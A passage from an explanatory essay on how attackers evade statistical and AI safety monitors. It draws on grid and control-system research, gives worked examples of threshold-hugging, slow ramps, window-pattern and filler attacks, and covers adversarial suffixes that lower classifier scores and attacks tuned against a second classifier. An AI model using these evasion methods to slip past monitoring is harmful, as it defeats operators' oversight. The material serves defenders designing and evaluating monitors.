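| Repeats every 100 points | 0.28–0.63 | 0.00 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Random for 100 points, then constant | 0.31–0.59 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.00 |
| Random for 100 points, then repeating | 0.26–0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These results match the theory. Lengthening the fixed reference window to 150 points exposed the repeating pattern, because one and a half repetitions had a different average from a whole one.

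The high p-values could themselves be a clue to manipulation. Two random samples of unchanged data give a p-value below 0.1 in one test out of ten. In the repeating streams, even the smallest p-value was above 0.27 in about nine runs out of ten, so the windows resembled each other more closely than chance would explain, probably because the researchers fixed in advance which points came from P and which from Q. An attacker who mixed the two at random would avoid this excessive regularity but would occasionally trigger an alarm by chance.

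These patterns are also limited in a way the grid attack is not, because an attacker can subtract from a meter reading but can't make a new source's share of messages negative. If the reference data contain nothing from that source, any later messages from it raise the average. The attacker therefore needs either filler that restores the average or material that is already in the reference data. For example, harmful requests might make up 1% of the reference data, spread evenly over the week. If the attackers save them all for Sunday, when fewer moderators are working, Sunday's share rises to 7% and the other days' shares fall to zero, but the share in every seven-day window is still 1%.

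Combining monitors with different window lengths leaves fewer patterns undetected. A pair with sliding windows of five and seven days misses only patterns that repeat every day. Hinder and colleagues also find that window attacks do not work on block-based detectors, which test for any dependence on time within a single window, without splitting it in two. Their 2024 survey, *One or two things we know about concept drift*, notes that one such detector makes fewer assumptions than others but needs more data. A very fast alternation would probably still look like a steady mixture.

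The choice of window also affects what operators see when nobody is attacking. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) describe a stream whose average climbs steadily from 0 to 10. A monitor that splits the stream in the middle compares averages of about 2.5 and 7.5, and so finds half the true difference between start and end. They point out that operators can rarely check such findings, because real streams have no labels showing when the source changed.

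### The water network

An operator can also use the patterns a monitor misses to avoid false alarms. Hinder and colleagues demonstrate this with pressure measurements from a water distribution network. They wanted to detect leaks, but people use less water at night and change their usage at weekends. The monitor detected the weekends when it used one-day windows, but mainly detected the leak when it used one-week windows, since consecutive weeks contain the same cycle of demand. They also tried 6½-day windows to check that the result depended on matching the cycle and not on an unstable algorithm.

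With a one-week window, the monitor treats any pattern that repeats weekly as normal, whatever its cause. Suppose a contractor fills a tanker from a hydrant every Saturday night without permission. If the thefts began before the monitoring did, each week looks like the last. If they began later, the monitor may react to the first Saturday, but within two weeks both windows include a theft and no longer differ.

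The same tradeoff occurs whenever operators teach an AI monitor that some change is natural. The Swahili conversations that Feng and colleagues added to their reference data stopped most false alarms, but they may also have made harmful Swahili conversations harder to detect. WATCH adapts to new mixtures of familiar patients or customers, which would benefit a fraud ring that brings in more customers of a familiar kind.

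Operators can't avoid this by accepting no natural change, because they would get too many false alarms, but they can accept a narrower range of it. If they forecast the pressure at each hour of the week from a period without theft, the ordinary cycle would match the forecast, while the theft would leave a residual every Saturday night. The one-week window is easier to set up, but it accepts any pattern that repeats weekly, including theft.

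### Changes outside the statistic

Even with well-chosen windows, a monitor can miss changes that its statistic doesn't measure. Hinder and colleagues call these metric adversarials. For example, running a KS test on each feature separately misses changes that affect only the correlation between features. In one experiment, *One or two things we know about concept drift* generated two correlated features and then reversed the sign of the correlation, which left each feature's own distribution unchanged. Over 500 runs, the KS tests did little better than chance, while kernel methods such as MMD did not have this problem. The attacker in Kulinski and colleagues' work, who replays one sensor's old readings, evades per-feature tests in the same way.

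The survey also advises against using a learned model's error to detect anomalies, such as the error of a network that compresses and reconstructs data. The researchers had previously constructed changes that go undetected for many important kinds of model because they do not affect what the model learns.

MMD is a partial exception to the principle that every statistic ignores something. With a suitable measure of similarity, including the common exponential one, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so with unlimited data it would detect any difference between the distributions in two windows. Real windows are small, though, and *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can exploit this. The researchers took two sets of images, such as cats and dogs, and made small changes to the second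 set with projected gradient descent, choosing each step to lower the test's statistic. The tests then failed to detect that the two sets came from different distributions.

Running several tests together sometimes stopped an attack aimed at one of them but almost always failed against an attack that lowered all their statistics at once. The tests became considerably more robust when the researchers trained MMD's similarity measure on attacked images. The attacker in these experiments could alter every image in the second set, but most attackers of a deployed model control only part of the traffic.

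Even a perfect test of the inputs does not measure what they mean. If fraudsters copy honest customers so well that the distribution of payments stays the same, a monitor that checks only payments cannot detect the fraud. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls such fraud "structurally undetectable" by methods that work without labels. Its experiment corrupted the labels and left the distribution of the inputs unchanged, so it was almost inevitable that the monitoring system detected none of the changes in any of five monitoring windows. The false readings in the three-bus grid are the same situation. The experiment did not test whether real fraudsters can imitate customers this closely.

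### When the monitor relies on the classifier it watches

Grid operators use the same matrix H to estimate the state and to check the readings, so false readings that fit H corrupt the estimate and pass the check. A monitor of a safety classifier's scores has a similar weakness, because an attacker only needs to lower the score for the monitor to receive a number that looks harmless.

This helps to explain why DeBERTa's score monitor nearly always missed the 22 successful suffix attacks in Leong's test. The small number of prompts probably also contributed, since Llama Guard's monitor raised a valid alarm in only 14 of 40 runs even though Llama Guard gave most of the same prompts high scores, with an average of 0.77 compared with 0.05 for the reference data. The software also cut off the suffixes of four long prompts. DeBERTa then scored those prompts between 0.75 and 1.00, but its monitor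 still nearly always missed the attacks.

A simple classifier could separate DeBERTa's internal representations of prompts with suffixes almost perfectly from those of the reference data. When Leong split the reference data at random and repeated the calculation, DeBERTa's representations showed no such separation, so the result was not just a product of having many dimensions and few examples. Monitoring the representations might therefore catch an attack that doesn't show up in the scores. But such a monitor would also react to many natural shifts, and an attacker who knew about it could try to keep the representations normal too.

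Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, tried to fool a malware classifier without disturbing the distribution of its scores. They measured the disturbance with the population stability index (PSI), which sorts scores into bins and compares the share in each:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 is negligible and one above 0.25 is large. The attacker had full access to the classifier and could change each feature by up to a fixed number of standard deviations.

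| Attack | Largest change per feature | Malware that passed as harmless | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt to hide | 0.005 | 3.1% | 0.103 |
| No attempt to hide | 0.1 | 72.0% | 0.511 |
| Penalty for changing the relative sizes of the features | 0.1 | 52.7% | 0.378 |
| Penalty for moving far from the original file | 0.2 | 3.5% | 0.090 |

No attack in the table both fooled the classifier often and kept the PSI low. Some of the malware that passed in the low-PSI attacks may have been files the classifier would have missed anyway, since it also made mistakes on unaltered data.

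This looks more encouraging than Leong's result, but operators usually cannot make the comparison behind it. Acharya and Zhang compared the scores of altered malware with the scores of the same malware before the attack. An operator without labels doesn't know which files are malware and sees only the scores of all the traffic. In the chatbot example, the share of messages scoring above 0.5 fell from 4% to 2%. With two bins, this gives a PSI of only 0.014, even if the fall came from attackers disguising half of all high-scoring messages. The experiment also changed only the numbers that describe the files, so it did not establish that the altered malware would still run.

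A drift detector separate from the classifier gives the attacker a second obstacle. Yang and colleagues attacked a malware classifier and such a detector together, assuming that people inspect the 500 files the detector ranks as most unusual. The attacker had a tenth of the training data and used it to train substitute models. In one of the two datasets, the attacker could change only 17 of 2,381 features without breaking the program, and could only increase their values.

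Against the classifier alone, the attack's success rate in that dataset rose from 78% to 100% as the allowed changes grew. With the detector CADE added, larger changes eventually made the attack less successful. CADE measures how far a file lies from the centre of each class, and very large feature values moved the malware away from the centre of the harmless class even though the classifier accepted it. Another detector, Transcendent, measures distance from the boundary between the classes, so large changes could help the attacker by moving a file far enough past the boundary to appear clearly harmless. The best attack therefore depends on which detector the operators use.

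### How far the comparison with the grid holds

The grid attack is exact because the monitor's model is linear and known, so a formula gives the false readings. Most AI monitors use learned, nonlinear models, which usually have no such formula. Attackers have to search for inputs that work, and those inputs may fool only one model, like the prompts that fooled DeBERTa but not Llama Guard. The window patterns are a partial exception because they follow from an equation, but the match holds only on average, and Hinder and colleagues warn that it may be numerically unstable.

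The grid theorem therefore does not prove that an attacker can evade every AI monitor without leaving a trace. But the lack of a formula offers little protection, since researchers reported in 2025 that adaptive attackers had defeated 12 published defences for language models.

Secrecy helps defenders of AI monitors more than defenders of the grid, where an attacker can learn the rules that connect the meters by recording their readings. Users can often see whether a classifier blocked a message, but they normally can't see whether a monitor raised an alarm, so someone trying to evade the monitor by trial and error gets little feedback until the operators act. An attacker who doesn't know which detector is used or how long its windows are also has to guess which disguise to use. Secrecy still doesn't give complete protection, as Yang and colleagues' substitute models illustrate.

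Operators can also limit how often people may try. Leong found that ready-made jailbreak templates got past fine-tuned safety classifiers only 1% of the time. An automated method that rewrites the prompt after each failure succeeded on one of 30 prompts (3.3%), with up to 20 attempts each. These tests were small and didn't include several stronger methods that need only queries. The attacks that worked well used gradients, which show how each change to the text would affect the score and normally require the model's weights to calculate.

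Operators can make secrecy last longer by varying the lengths of their windows unpredictably, because a pattern that suits one length may fail at the next, as the change from 100 to 150 points showed. This resembles moving target defence in the grid. Varying the lengths works less well against patterns that fit many windows, such as a burst at the same hour every day, which fits every window that is a whole number of days long.

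The attacker has advantages too. Anyone can download Llama Guard or ShieldGemma and search for prompts that evade it on their own computer, where no operator can notice or limit the attempts. If a company uses the downloaded classifier unchanged, the attacker can also calculate the scores the company's monitor would receive, much as a grid attacker can calculate the residual before sending false readings.

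Unlike an attacker on the grid, who is limited to the existing meters, an attacker on a chatbot can add as many inputs as the service accepts. A program could write the 2,400 harmless messages in the opening example with little effort. Limits on new accounts and on messages per account make such filler harder to send, though they also affect ordinary users.

Perhaps the most important difference is that no physical law ties one user's messages to another's. In the three-bus grid, two trusted meters are enough to expose a false reading from the third. But even if nine out of ten chatbot users are trusted, their messages can't be used to check the tenth's, because the tenth can send anything without contradicting them. Grid-style consistency checks are therefore most useful inside the operators' own software, where several programs may record the same message.

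## How much a hidden manipulation can achieve

Evading a monitor usually costs an attacker something. Someone who could add 500 words to the chatbot's recorded message length in one day may have to add one or two a day to avoid an alarm. That takes longer, and the operators may discover the intrusion in some other way before it does much harm. A monitor that attackers can evade may therefore still be worth running, but its operators need to know how much harm it leaves possible. (False readings that exactly fit a power grid's model are an exception, because the threshold doesn't limit them at all.)

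### What an attacker can reach without an alarm

Control engineers use a reachable set to describe the danger that remains despite monitoring. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks*, define it as all the errors in the estimated state that an attacker can cause without changing the normal alarm rate. They assume the attacker knows the whole system, including the monitor, and can change every sensor reading.

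The Kalman filter that tracks average message length has a gain of 0.5, and its innovations have a standard deviation of 2 words. An attacker who controls the recorded figure and knows the filter's prediction can choose every innovation. At the 5% level, the chi-squared test raises an alarm when an innovation exceeds 3.92 words. The attacker can hold every innovation just below this threshold, which moves the estimate by almost 1.96 words a day.

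CUSUM limits the attacker more. The attacker can make one large push that brings the running total up to its threshold. After that, the daily score can't average more than the allowance of 1.2, so the attacker can hold a steady innovation of at most √(1.2 × 4) = 2.19 words, which moves the estimate by 1.1 words a day. To make full use of the first push, the attacker also has to know the current total, which depends on every reading since the last reset. Murguia and Ruths count this as an advantage of CUSUM in their comparison of the two tests.

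In that comparison, they derive upper bounds on the error for systems in which errors fade over time. The bound under chi-squared is √(α/a) times the bound under CUSUM, where α is the chi-squared threshold and a is CUSUM's allowance. In the messages example, the ratio is √(3.84/1.2) ≈ 1.8. In their simulated chemical reactor, with both tests set to a 2% false-alarm rate, the ratio was 1.28.

The error in the random walk has no such bound, because the effect of every push persists. If the average length returned a fifth of the way to its usual level each day, the error from pushes of the same size would level off at 9.8 words under chi-squared and 5.5 under CUSUM. In a system where errors grow by themselves, the error an attacker causes can grow without limit.

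An attacker who never triggers an alarm can stand out for that reason. At a 5% false-alarm rate, operators should expect five alarms in 100 days, and the probability of none is only 0.6%. A more careful attacker imitates the normal alarm rate. This can be far more damaging if operators watch only that rate, because an innovation of 1,000 words counts as one alarm, just as an innovation of 4 words does. The attacker could send any number on one day in twenty. Murguia and Ruths show that the reachable set is then unlimited, and that operators can limit it by also checking the average and spread of the innovations.

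Operators can shrink the set further by lowering the filter's gain, so that each false reading moves the estimate less. In one simulation, Murguia and Ruths cut the gain for the measured quantity from 1.16 to 0.13 while keeping the effect of noise on the residual within a fixed limit. Lowering the gain also weakens the effect of true readings, and a gain of zero would remove it entirely, so a filter that resists manipulation is usually slower to follow a real change in the users.

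### A slow ramp

An attacker can stay hard to notice without knowing the filter's prediction. They could add 0.5 words to the recorded average on the first day, 1 on the second, 1.5 on the third and so on. The filter would lag behind, as it did when messages slowly grew longer, and its innovations would settle at an average of 1 word.

With that average, the chi-squared test raises an alarm on about 8% of days instead of 5%. Over 100 days, operators would see about eight alarms instead of five, a difference that chance could easily explain. Meanwhile, the estimate would have moved by about 50 words.

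Averaging the innovations reveals the ramp. The average of 100 ordinary innovations has a standard deviation of 2/√100 = 0.2, so an average of 1 is five standard deviations from zero. But a true rise of 0.5 words a day would produce the same average. This filter moves its estimate by half of each innovation, so the average of 100 innovations is always the estimate's total movement divided by 50. The test can therefore detect that the estimate has moved unusually far, but it can't identify the cause.

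It still limits the attacker a great deal:

| Test | Furthest the attacker can move the estimate in 100 days without an alarm |
|---|---|
| Chi-squared on each day's innovation, 5% level | 196 words |
| CUSUM with an allowance of 1.2 | 110 words, plus the first push |
| Average of all 100 innovations, 5% level | 20 words |

Real changes among users would stay within the same 20 words in 95% of such periods. The averaging test therefore limits the attacker to shifts that users might well have caused.

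Averaging is also weak against an attacker who uses up most of the 20 words in a single day. The chi-squared test would catch that immediately, so it makes sense to run both. *Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection* (Hashemi, Verdugo German and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar trade-off. Smoothing the residual to remove noise makes slow anomalies easier to see but gives attackers room to hide rapid fluctuations.

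### The price of patience

*Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (Zhou and Hu, 2026) uses a log-likelihood ratio to measure how much evidence an attack leaves. The ratio compares how probable the innovations are with the attack and without it. The attacker weighs the damage against the average of this ratio and a penalty for interfering directly with the system.

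For a steady shift of μ in the innovations, the expected evidence is μ²/2S per reading, where S is the innovation variance. The ramp of 0.5 words a day gives 1/8 = 0.125 a day, or 12.5 after 100 days. If the attacker takes 400 days to move the estimate by the same 50 words, the average innovation falls to 0.25 and the total evidence to 3.1. For a given change in the estimate, the total evidence is inversely proportional to the time taken, and moving the estimate twice as far in the same time quadruples it.

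Zhou and Hu found the same trade-off in simulations. When the attacker gave more weight to damage, the attacks became more effective but easier to detect. Their optimised attacks did more damage than random or wave-shaped ones and were also harder to detect.

Zhou and Hu also explain why the chi-squared test is weak against steady pushes. As readings become more frequent, its score increasingly reflects only the size of the random fluctuations, which a steady push doesn't change. The likelihood ratio does respond to the push, but calculating it requires a description of the attack, which operators would have to estimate from the same innovations. They outline such a detector and leave testing it to future work.

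### Measuring monitors by the harm they allow

Most evaluations report how many attacks a monitor detects. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, explain why this count can mislead. They worked with a room-sized water treatment plant that adds acid to control the water's pH. In their first tests, they falsified pH readings so that the pump kept adding acid, and also made the pump ignore commands to stop. A CUSUM test detected every attack they tried.

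It is very easy to create attacks that a monitor can detect, but an attacker who knows the monitor's threshold will choose an attack that stays below it. If the operators lower the threshold, the attacker will adjust again. Every monitor has a detection rate of zero against this attacker, so operators can't use the rate to compare monitors.

Urbina and colleagues therefore compare two other quantities: the largest deviation an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time, and the average time between false alarms. The second is easier to interpret than a false-alarm rate. A rate of 0.1% means a false alarm every 17 minutes if the monitor tests once a second, but only one every six weeks if it tests once an hour.

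Monitors that had looked equally good differed on this measure. A pH below 5 damages the plant's membranes and pipes, and an undetected attacker could always push the pH that low given enough time. This took more than five minutes with the best of three models of the plant and less than three minutes with the other two. An operator who needs four minutes to shut off the acid would be in time only with the best model.

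In another part of the plant, the attacker tried to make a water tank overflow by reporting that the level was rising more slowly than it was. A test that judged each reading separately could prevent this only with thresholds so low that they caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented it with about one false alarm every 170 minutes. On recordings from a working American water utility, CUSUM again limited the attacker more than the test of separate readings did. A model that predicted each signal from correlated signals also limited the attacker more, if the attacker controlled only one of the signals.

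The harm also depends on what the system does with its readings. In a simulated power grid, Urbina and colleagues let the attacker take over the equipment that regulates the grid's frequency. When the controller corrected for accumulated past errors, the attacker could cause a large deviation, but it soon faded to zero. The same controller gave no long-term protection against false sensor readings.

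Other researchers measure harm differently. *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems* (2018) uses the probability that a critical quantity leaves its safe range. *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* (2021) estimates the shortest time in which an attacker could cause damage before being detected. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) uses such a time to set two levels of warning. Operators get the first while they still have time for precautions, and the second when only more drastic action would be fast enough.

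### Models that adapt to the attacker's data

All these limits assume that the monitor's baseline for normal data stays fixed. Many AI systems instead update themselves from recent data, and an attacker can exploit the updates. Researchers call this adversarial concept drift.

Korycki and Krawczyk describe two signals that many drift detectors use to control model updates. The first, a warning, makes the system store recent data and train a replacement model on it in the background. The second puts the replacement into service. An attacker who sends enough false examples to trigger both signals can have the old model removed and supply part of the training data for the new one.

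An attacker can also delay an update that the model needs. Suppose a detector compares the model's error rate on older and newer data and triggers an update if the rate has risen by at least 15 percentage points. A real change then raises the error rate from 5% to 30%. If the attacker adds one easy example for every genuine one, and the model gets only 5% of the easy ones wrong, the overall error rate rises to 17.5%. That is an increase of 12.5 points, so the detector doesn't trigger an update and the model keeps making mistakes on genuine data. Alternatively, the attacker can let the update happen but add false examples to the update's training data, so that the model adapts in the wrong direction.

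Updating more often doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Attackers tailor their inputs to the deployed classifier, so each new version gives them something new to study and evade. Zhou and Hu simulated several rounds of this in a control system. After each round, the defender learned exactly what the attack had been and adjusted to it, and the attacker then designed a new one. With every round, the attacks grew larger and the defender did worse.

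The early experiments on this problem used classifiers much simpler than today's language models. In 2018, Sethi and Kantardzic simulated adversarial drift in cybersecurity data. They reported that conventional methods with few labels failed to detect it, while their own method detected it with labels for less than 6% of the data on average. Their method combines several models and sets traps in parts of the feature space where malicious inputs are likely to appear. In 2020, Korycki and Krawczyk proposed a drift detector that limits the influence of corrupted examples, and a measure of how much a detector's performance falls as attackers inject more such examples. More recent work studies harder cases. In Yang and colleagues' 2026 study, for example, the attacker plants correctly labelled files.

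If attackers learn enough about the training data, they can imitate legitimate inputs so closely that no classifier using the existing features can separate the two. Retraining then no longer helps, and the operators have to find new features, which is slow. Sethi and Kantardzic also argue that operators should try to prevent this outcome even if doing so makes the classifier slightly easier to evade. This seems right for systems that have to run for years, because operators can recover from an evasion they can detect and learn from.

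### Frozen and moving references

Monitors face the same problem when they update their reference data. Suppose a monitor compares each week's average message length with that of a reference week and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than 5 words. The reference can stay frozen at the first week or move forward so that it is always the previous week. The table uses the same random walk and sampling errors as the Kalman filter example, and the attacker adds a further 0.25 words each day.

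| Situation | Chance of an alarm with a frozen reference | Chance of an alarm with a moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, after four weeks | 33% | 3% |
| No attack, after a year | 79% | 3% |
| Attack, after a year | Almost 100% | 8% |

After a year without an attack, the frozen reference raises an alarm in most weeks because the users have changed, so operators would probably have stopped paying attention to it. The moving reference avoids these alarms, but the attacker can shift it gradually. Each week's false increase becomes part of the reference for the next, and after a year of these increases the recorded average is 91 words too high.

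Operators can keep both references and replace the frozen one only after a person has examined what changed. The moving reference detects sudden jumps, and the frozen one limits how far an attacker can shift the average between reviews. In this example, monthly reviews would limit the shift to about 7 words. However, the reviewer would need evidence other than the average.

### What to measure for an AI monitor

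A monitor can seem slow when its delay is measured in total messages, even if attackers send few messages before it detects them. In Leong's simulation of safety-classifier monitors, CUSUM took about 930 messages to detect a shift in 4% of the traffic, but if attackers caused the shift, only about 37 of those messages would be theirs. The KS test needed a shift in a much larger share of the traffic, so it could miss these attackers for much longer. On a service with 10,000 messages a day, they would be sending 400 a day.

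A fuller comparison would give the attackers a chance to adapt to each monitor:

1. *Choose a unit of harm.* For a chatbot this could be the number of harmful answers it gives, since a harmful request that it refuses does little damage. For a bank it could be money lost.
2. *Equalise the false alarms.* Set every monitor to the same average time between false alarms on real traffic.
3. *Search for the worst undetected attack.* Tell testers how each monitor works, and let them cause as much simulated harm as they can in a day, a week and a month without an alarm.
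4. *Report the harm beside the detection rate.* The detection rate for known attacks remains useful, because many attackers reuse old methods and don't know about the monitor.

The third step gives weaker assurance for AI models than for control systems. Murguia and Ruths can calculate an upper bound on the error an attacker can cause because their system follows known linear equations. Testers of a chatbot can only report the worst attack they found, and a more skilled attacker might find a worse one. Their result is still useful for comparing monitors if they put equal effort into testing each.

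Harm per day is also only a good measure when harm adds up gradually. A bank can survive a small, steady loss to fraud, so a monitor that limits thieves to small amounts is useful. But one complete answer to a request for help with a dangerous weapon could be all an attacker needs. For such requests, operators need to know how likely any one of them is to succeed, and a monitor that takes 930 messages to react can do little to reduce that probability.

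## Evidence the attacker cannot shape, and how to weigh it

In the three-bus power grid, no test of the meter readings could expose the false ones, but a phone call to the power station could. The call works because the attacker controls the meters but not the person who answers. Protected meters help for the same reason. To learn the cause of a shift, operators need evidence from a place, a time or a person outside the attacker's control.

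### A detector at each end

Most control systems check sensor readings at the controller. A detector there uses the commands the controller sent to predict the readings that should come back. An attacker on the network can defeat this check with a covert attack, which changes the commands and then subtracts the effect of the change from the readings.

Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, add a second detector beside the machine. This detector runs a copy of the controller on the readings as they leave the sensors, and compares the command the copy calculates with the command that arrives at the machine.

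Suppose a controller keeps a water tank at a target level by ordering the pump, once a minute, to correct half of any difference the gauge shows. The tank is at its target, so the order is 0 litres. An attacker changes the order to +3 litres and, a minute later, subtracts 3 litres from the gauge reading sent to the controller. The controller receives the expected difference of 0, so the first detector raises no alarm. Beside the tank, the gauge still shows 3 litres above the target. The right order would be −1.5 litres, but the attacker has changed it to +3 again, so the second detector raises an alarm.

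If a leak drains 3 litres instead, the controller receives an unexpected reading of −3 and the first detector raises an alarm. The controller then orders +1.5, which is correct for that reading, so the second detector raises no alarm.

| Alarm at the controller | Alarm at the machine | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Normal operation |
| Yes | No | Fault |
| No | Yes | Hidden attack |
| Yes | Yes | Fault and hidden attack |

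An attacker can evade both detectors only if the changes fit the machine's equations and the controller's at the same time. Xue and colleagues prove that no attack that only adds signals to the commands and readings can do this in a linear system without noise. With noise, both detectors need thresholds, and small attacks can stay below them.

In the drone simulation, a covert attack set off only the second detector, a fault set off only the first, and the two together set off both. A replay attack combined with a fault set off only the second, because the old recordings did not show the fault. An operator who followed the table would respond to the attack but leave the fault unrepaired.

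The conclusions in the table also depend on where the attacker acts. Someone who holds a lighter to a thermometer changes the reading before either detector receives it, so the table gives "fault". A clumsy attacker who adds 5 to every reading on the network sets off both detectors, and the table gives "fault and hidden attack" although nothing is broken. The second detector needs the target the operators have set. It usually can't get this in real time, so the method covers only targets that stay at zero or follow a fixed pattern.

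A chatbot's operators could build something similar by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, when a message enters the service and again when the classifier receives it. If the two hashes differ, something changed the message in between, as the truncation bug does. The operators can't learn anything about the person who wrote the message from a match.

### A secret signal in the commands

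Engineers use watermarking to expose replayed recordings. The controller adds small, secret, random changes to its commands and checks that the readings respond.

*Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking* (Salimi, Dey and Ahlén, 2018) explains how the watermark shows up in the innovations, the differences between readings and predictions. The controller's prediction includes the watermark's effect, and so do genuine readings, so the effect cancels out. If the tank's controller secretly orders 1 extra litre, both the prediction and the real gauge rise by 1. A recording does not rise, so the innovation is −1. A single −1 could be noise, but innovations that repeatedly move opposite to a secret random signal are hard to explain in any other way.

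Their test is a CUSUM that adds up how much more probable each innovation and watermark value, taken together, are under attack than in normal operation. The expected evidence per reading is

D = ½ ln(1/(1 − λ²)) + ½(v − 1 − ln v)

Here λ is the correlation between innovation and watermark during the attack, and v is the factor by which the attack changes the variance of the innovations. A test based on the innovations alone captures only the second term. For a small false-alarm probability p, the average delay is at most about ln(1/p)/D readings.

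A stronger watermark speeds up detection but disturbs the system more. The table applies the formulas to one of the simulated systems, with p at 1%. Control cost combines how far the system strays from its target with how much effort the controller uses.

| Variance of the watermark | Rise in control cost | Delay, innovations and watermark | Delay, innovations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 72 readings | 72 readings |
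| 0.2 | 22% | 43 readings | 57 readings |
| 1 | 112% | 16 readings | 28 readings |

The attacker in this example sends readings that vary more than real ones, so the innovations would eventually reveal the attack even without a watermark. If the attacker imitated real readings better, nearly all the evidence would have to come from the watermark.

The closest equivalent for an AI model is a set of trusted inputs with known answers. The chatbot's operators could write new harmful and harmless test messages every week and send them at random times from ordinary-looking accounts. If long test messages with a harmful ending suddenly score low, the software is probably cutting off the ending. If all the test messages score as before, the classifier and its software are working and the traffic must have changed. The test messages can't show whether the change comes from new users or from evasive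 wording, because neither affects them.

Testing a monitor on inputs with known answers can reveal faults like one Leong found. In a trial of language models as safety monitors, 12 of 31 models gave every message a risk score close to 1.0, including the harmless ones. The trial allowed only 16 tokens per reply, which some models used up on hidden reasoning, and the scoring program recorded their empty replies as 1.0. Leong had first suspected the models' training, but when Leong retested ten models with at least 200 tokens per reply, harmless messages averaged 0.0.

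The operators also have to check that the answers are correct. Leong hid secret factual questions in chat sessions, and spoofed replies passed in all 150 sessions with one model. The scoring program gave 0.7 to any reply that was neither empty nor a refusal, even if it was wrong.

### Logs joined with measurements

In *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks*, Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) study software that manages solar panels, batteries and other small power sources. They compare three records of the same value: the measurement at the device, the network packet that carries it, and the software's own log. If the measurement differs from the packet but the packet matches the log, the value changed on the network, which they treat as false data injection. If all three records agree on a value far outside the normal range, the device is probably faulty.

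They also trace which values in the program depend on which others. A result that doesn't follow from its inputs suggests memory corruption, an attack that overwrites the program's working memory.

The researchers worked through five cases. In two of them, the analyst correctly identified memory corruption because a power value in the program did not follow from the readings. One of these also had mildly unusual readings, which by themselves could have suggested a fault. The other three cases depended on comparing the records, shown here in millions:

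| True cause | Device | Packet | Software log | Analyst's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 1.972 | 1.972 | 1.972 | Fault |
| False data injection | 1.157 | 1.430 | 1.430 | False data injection |
| Fault, with an altered packet | 1.972 | 1.897 | 1.897 | False data injection |

The last conclusion is wrong about what caused the failure. An attacker had slightly changed one packet so that a real fault would look like an attack. The device's reading was as abnormal as in the first case, but the rules test for a fault only when all three records agree. Checking the device's reading separately would have revealed both the fault and the tampering.

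The method requires packet captures, detailed software logs and a history of normal values, and an analyst still has to pick out the relevant events and draw the conclusion. Ahsan and colleagues constructed the sequences of events themselves and give no error rate. Under their rules, every mismatch counts as hostile, although a failing router or a bug can also cause one.

For AI models, the equivalent of these logs is data provenance, a record of where each training or reference file came from, when it arrived and who has changed it since. If one supplier's labels shift, the operators can compare the file's current fingerprint with the one taken on delivery. A mismatch means the file changed in their own systems, but if the fingerprints match, the operators should investigate the supplier. Someone who can edit the records can also fake a match, so the operators should store them where the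 data pipeline's programs and staff can add entries but not alter existing ones.

### A second classifier

A message tailored to fool one classifier may not fool another. Leong tested this on 100 prompts, using a program that searched for a 20-token suffix to lower DeBERTa's score. The score ended below 0.5 in 49 cases. A second classifier then scored the same text, and the monitor raised an alarm if the gap between the two scores was larger than on 95% of clean inputs.

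With Llama Guard as the second classifier, the monitor flagged 37 of the 49 (75.5%). With Text-Moderation it flagged 46 (93.9%), and with both it flagged 48. Random suffixes of the same length set off the Llama Guard comparison in only 6 of 49 cases (12.2%), so gibberish alone does not explain most of the alarms.

The comparison reveals little when both models already judge the content harmful. In a separate test with two language models and 50 harmful prompts, the comparison flagged only one prompt (2%). Twenty of the prompts carried suffixes designed against DeBERTa, and these suffixes fooled neither language model. The low rate matters less than it might seem, because the first model would block such messages anyway. Still, agreement between two classifiers is no evidence that nobody is attacking.

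Attackers do better when they take the second classifier into account. Leong gave a simulated attacker the weights of two closely related versions of DeBERTa and let it try to lower both scores at once. It succeeded on 6 of the 13 prompts that both versions had first judged unsafe.

Another attacker tried to lower the first score, f₁, while keeping it close to the second, f₂, by minimising

f₁ + 2(f₂ − f₁)²

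If the second classifier stays certain (f₂ = 1), this sum is smallest at f₁ = 0.75. Lowering f₁ further would add more to the sum through disagreement than it took away. In 14 of 20 attempts f₁ stayed above 0.5, and in nine of those it ended between 0.745 and 0.758. With a different pair of versions, however, only 3 of 10 attempts failed. An attacker can also choose a different formula.

A general language model can serve as the second classifier too. GPT-4o mini flagged 41 of the 49 successful attacks and 7 of 1,000 harmless prompts. On average, the language models in this test gave harmful prompts much the same score with or without the suffix, so they seem to respond to the request itself. A flag from one of them is therefore evidence that the first classifier missed something harmful, but the cause could be a new dialect or subject brought by honest users rather than an attack. Language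 affects the second model's performance too. In Spanish, GPT-4o mini flagged only 31 of the 49 attacks.

### Accounts and timing

AI companies have published reports on how they tell coordinated traffic from ordinary use. The reports concern distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Distillation is a standard technique, but the companies forbid competitors to use it on their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges.

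Individual messages were poor evidence. A typical one asked the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, as many customers might. The campaigns were recognizable because tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt came from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. In one campaign, accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. In another, request metadata matched the public profiles of a laboratory's senior staff. During the third, Anthropic released a new model, and nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Other companies had also seen some of the same actors on their platforms.

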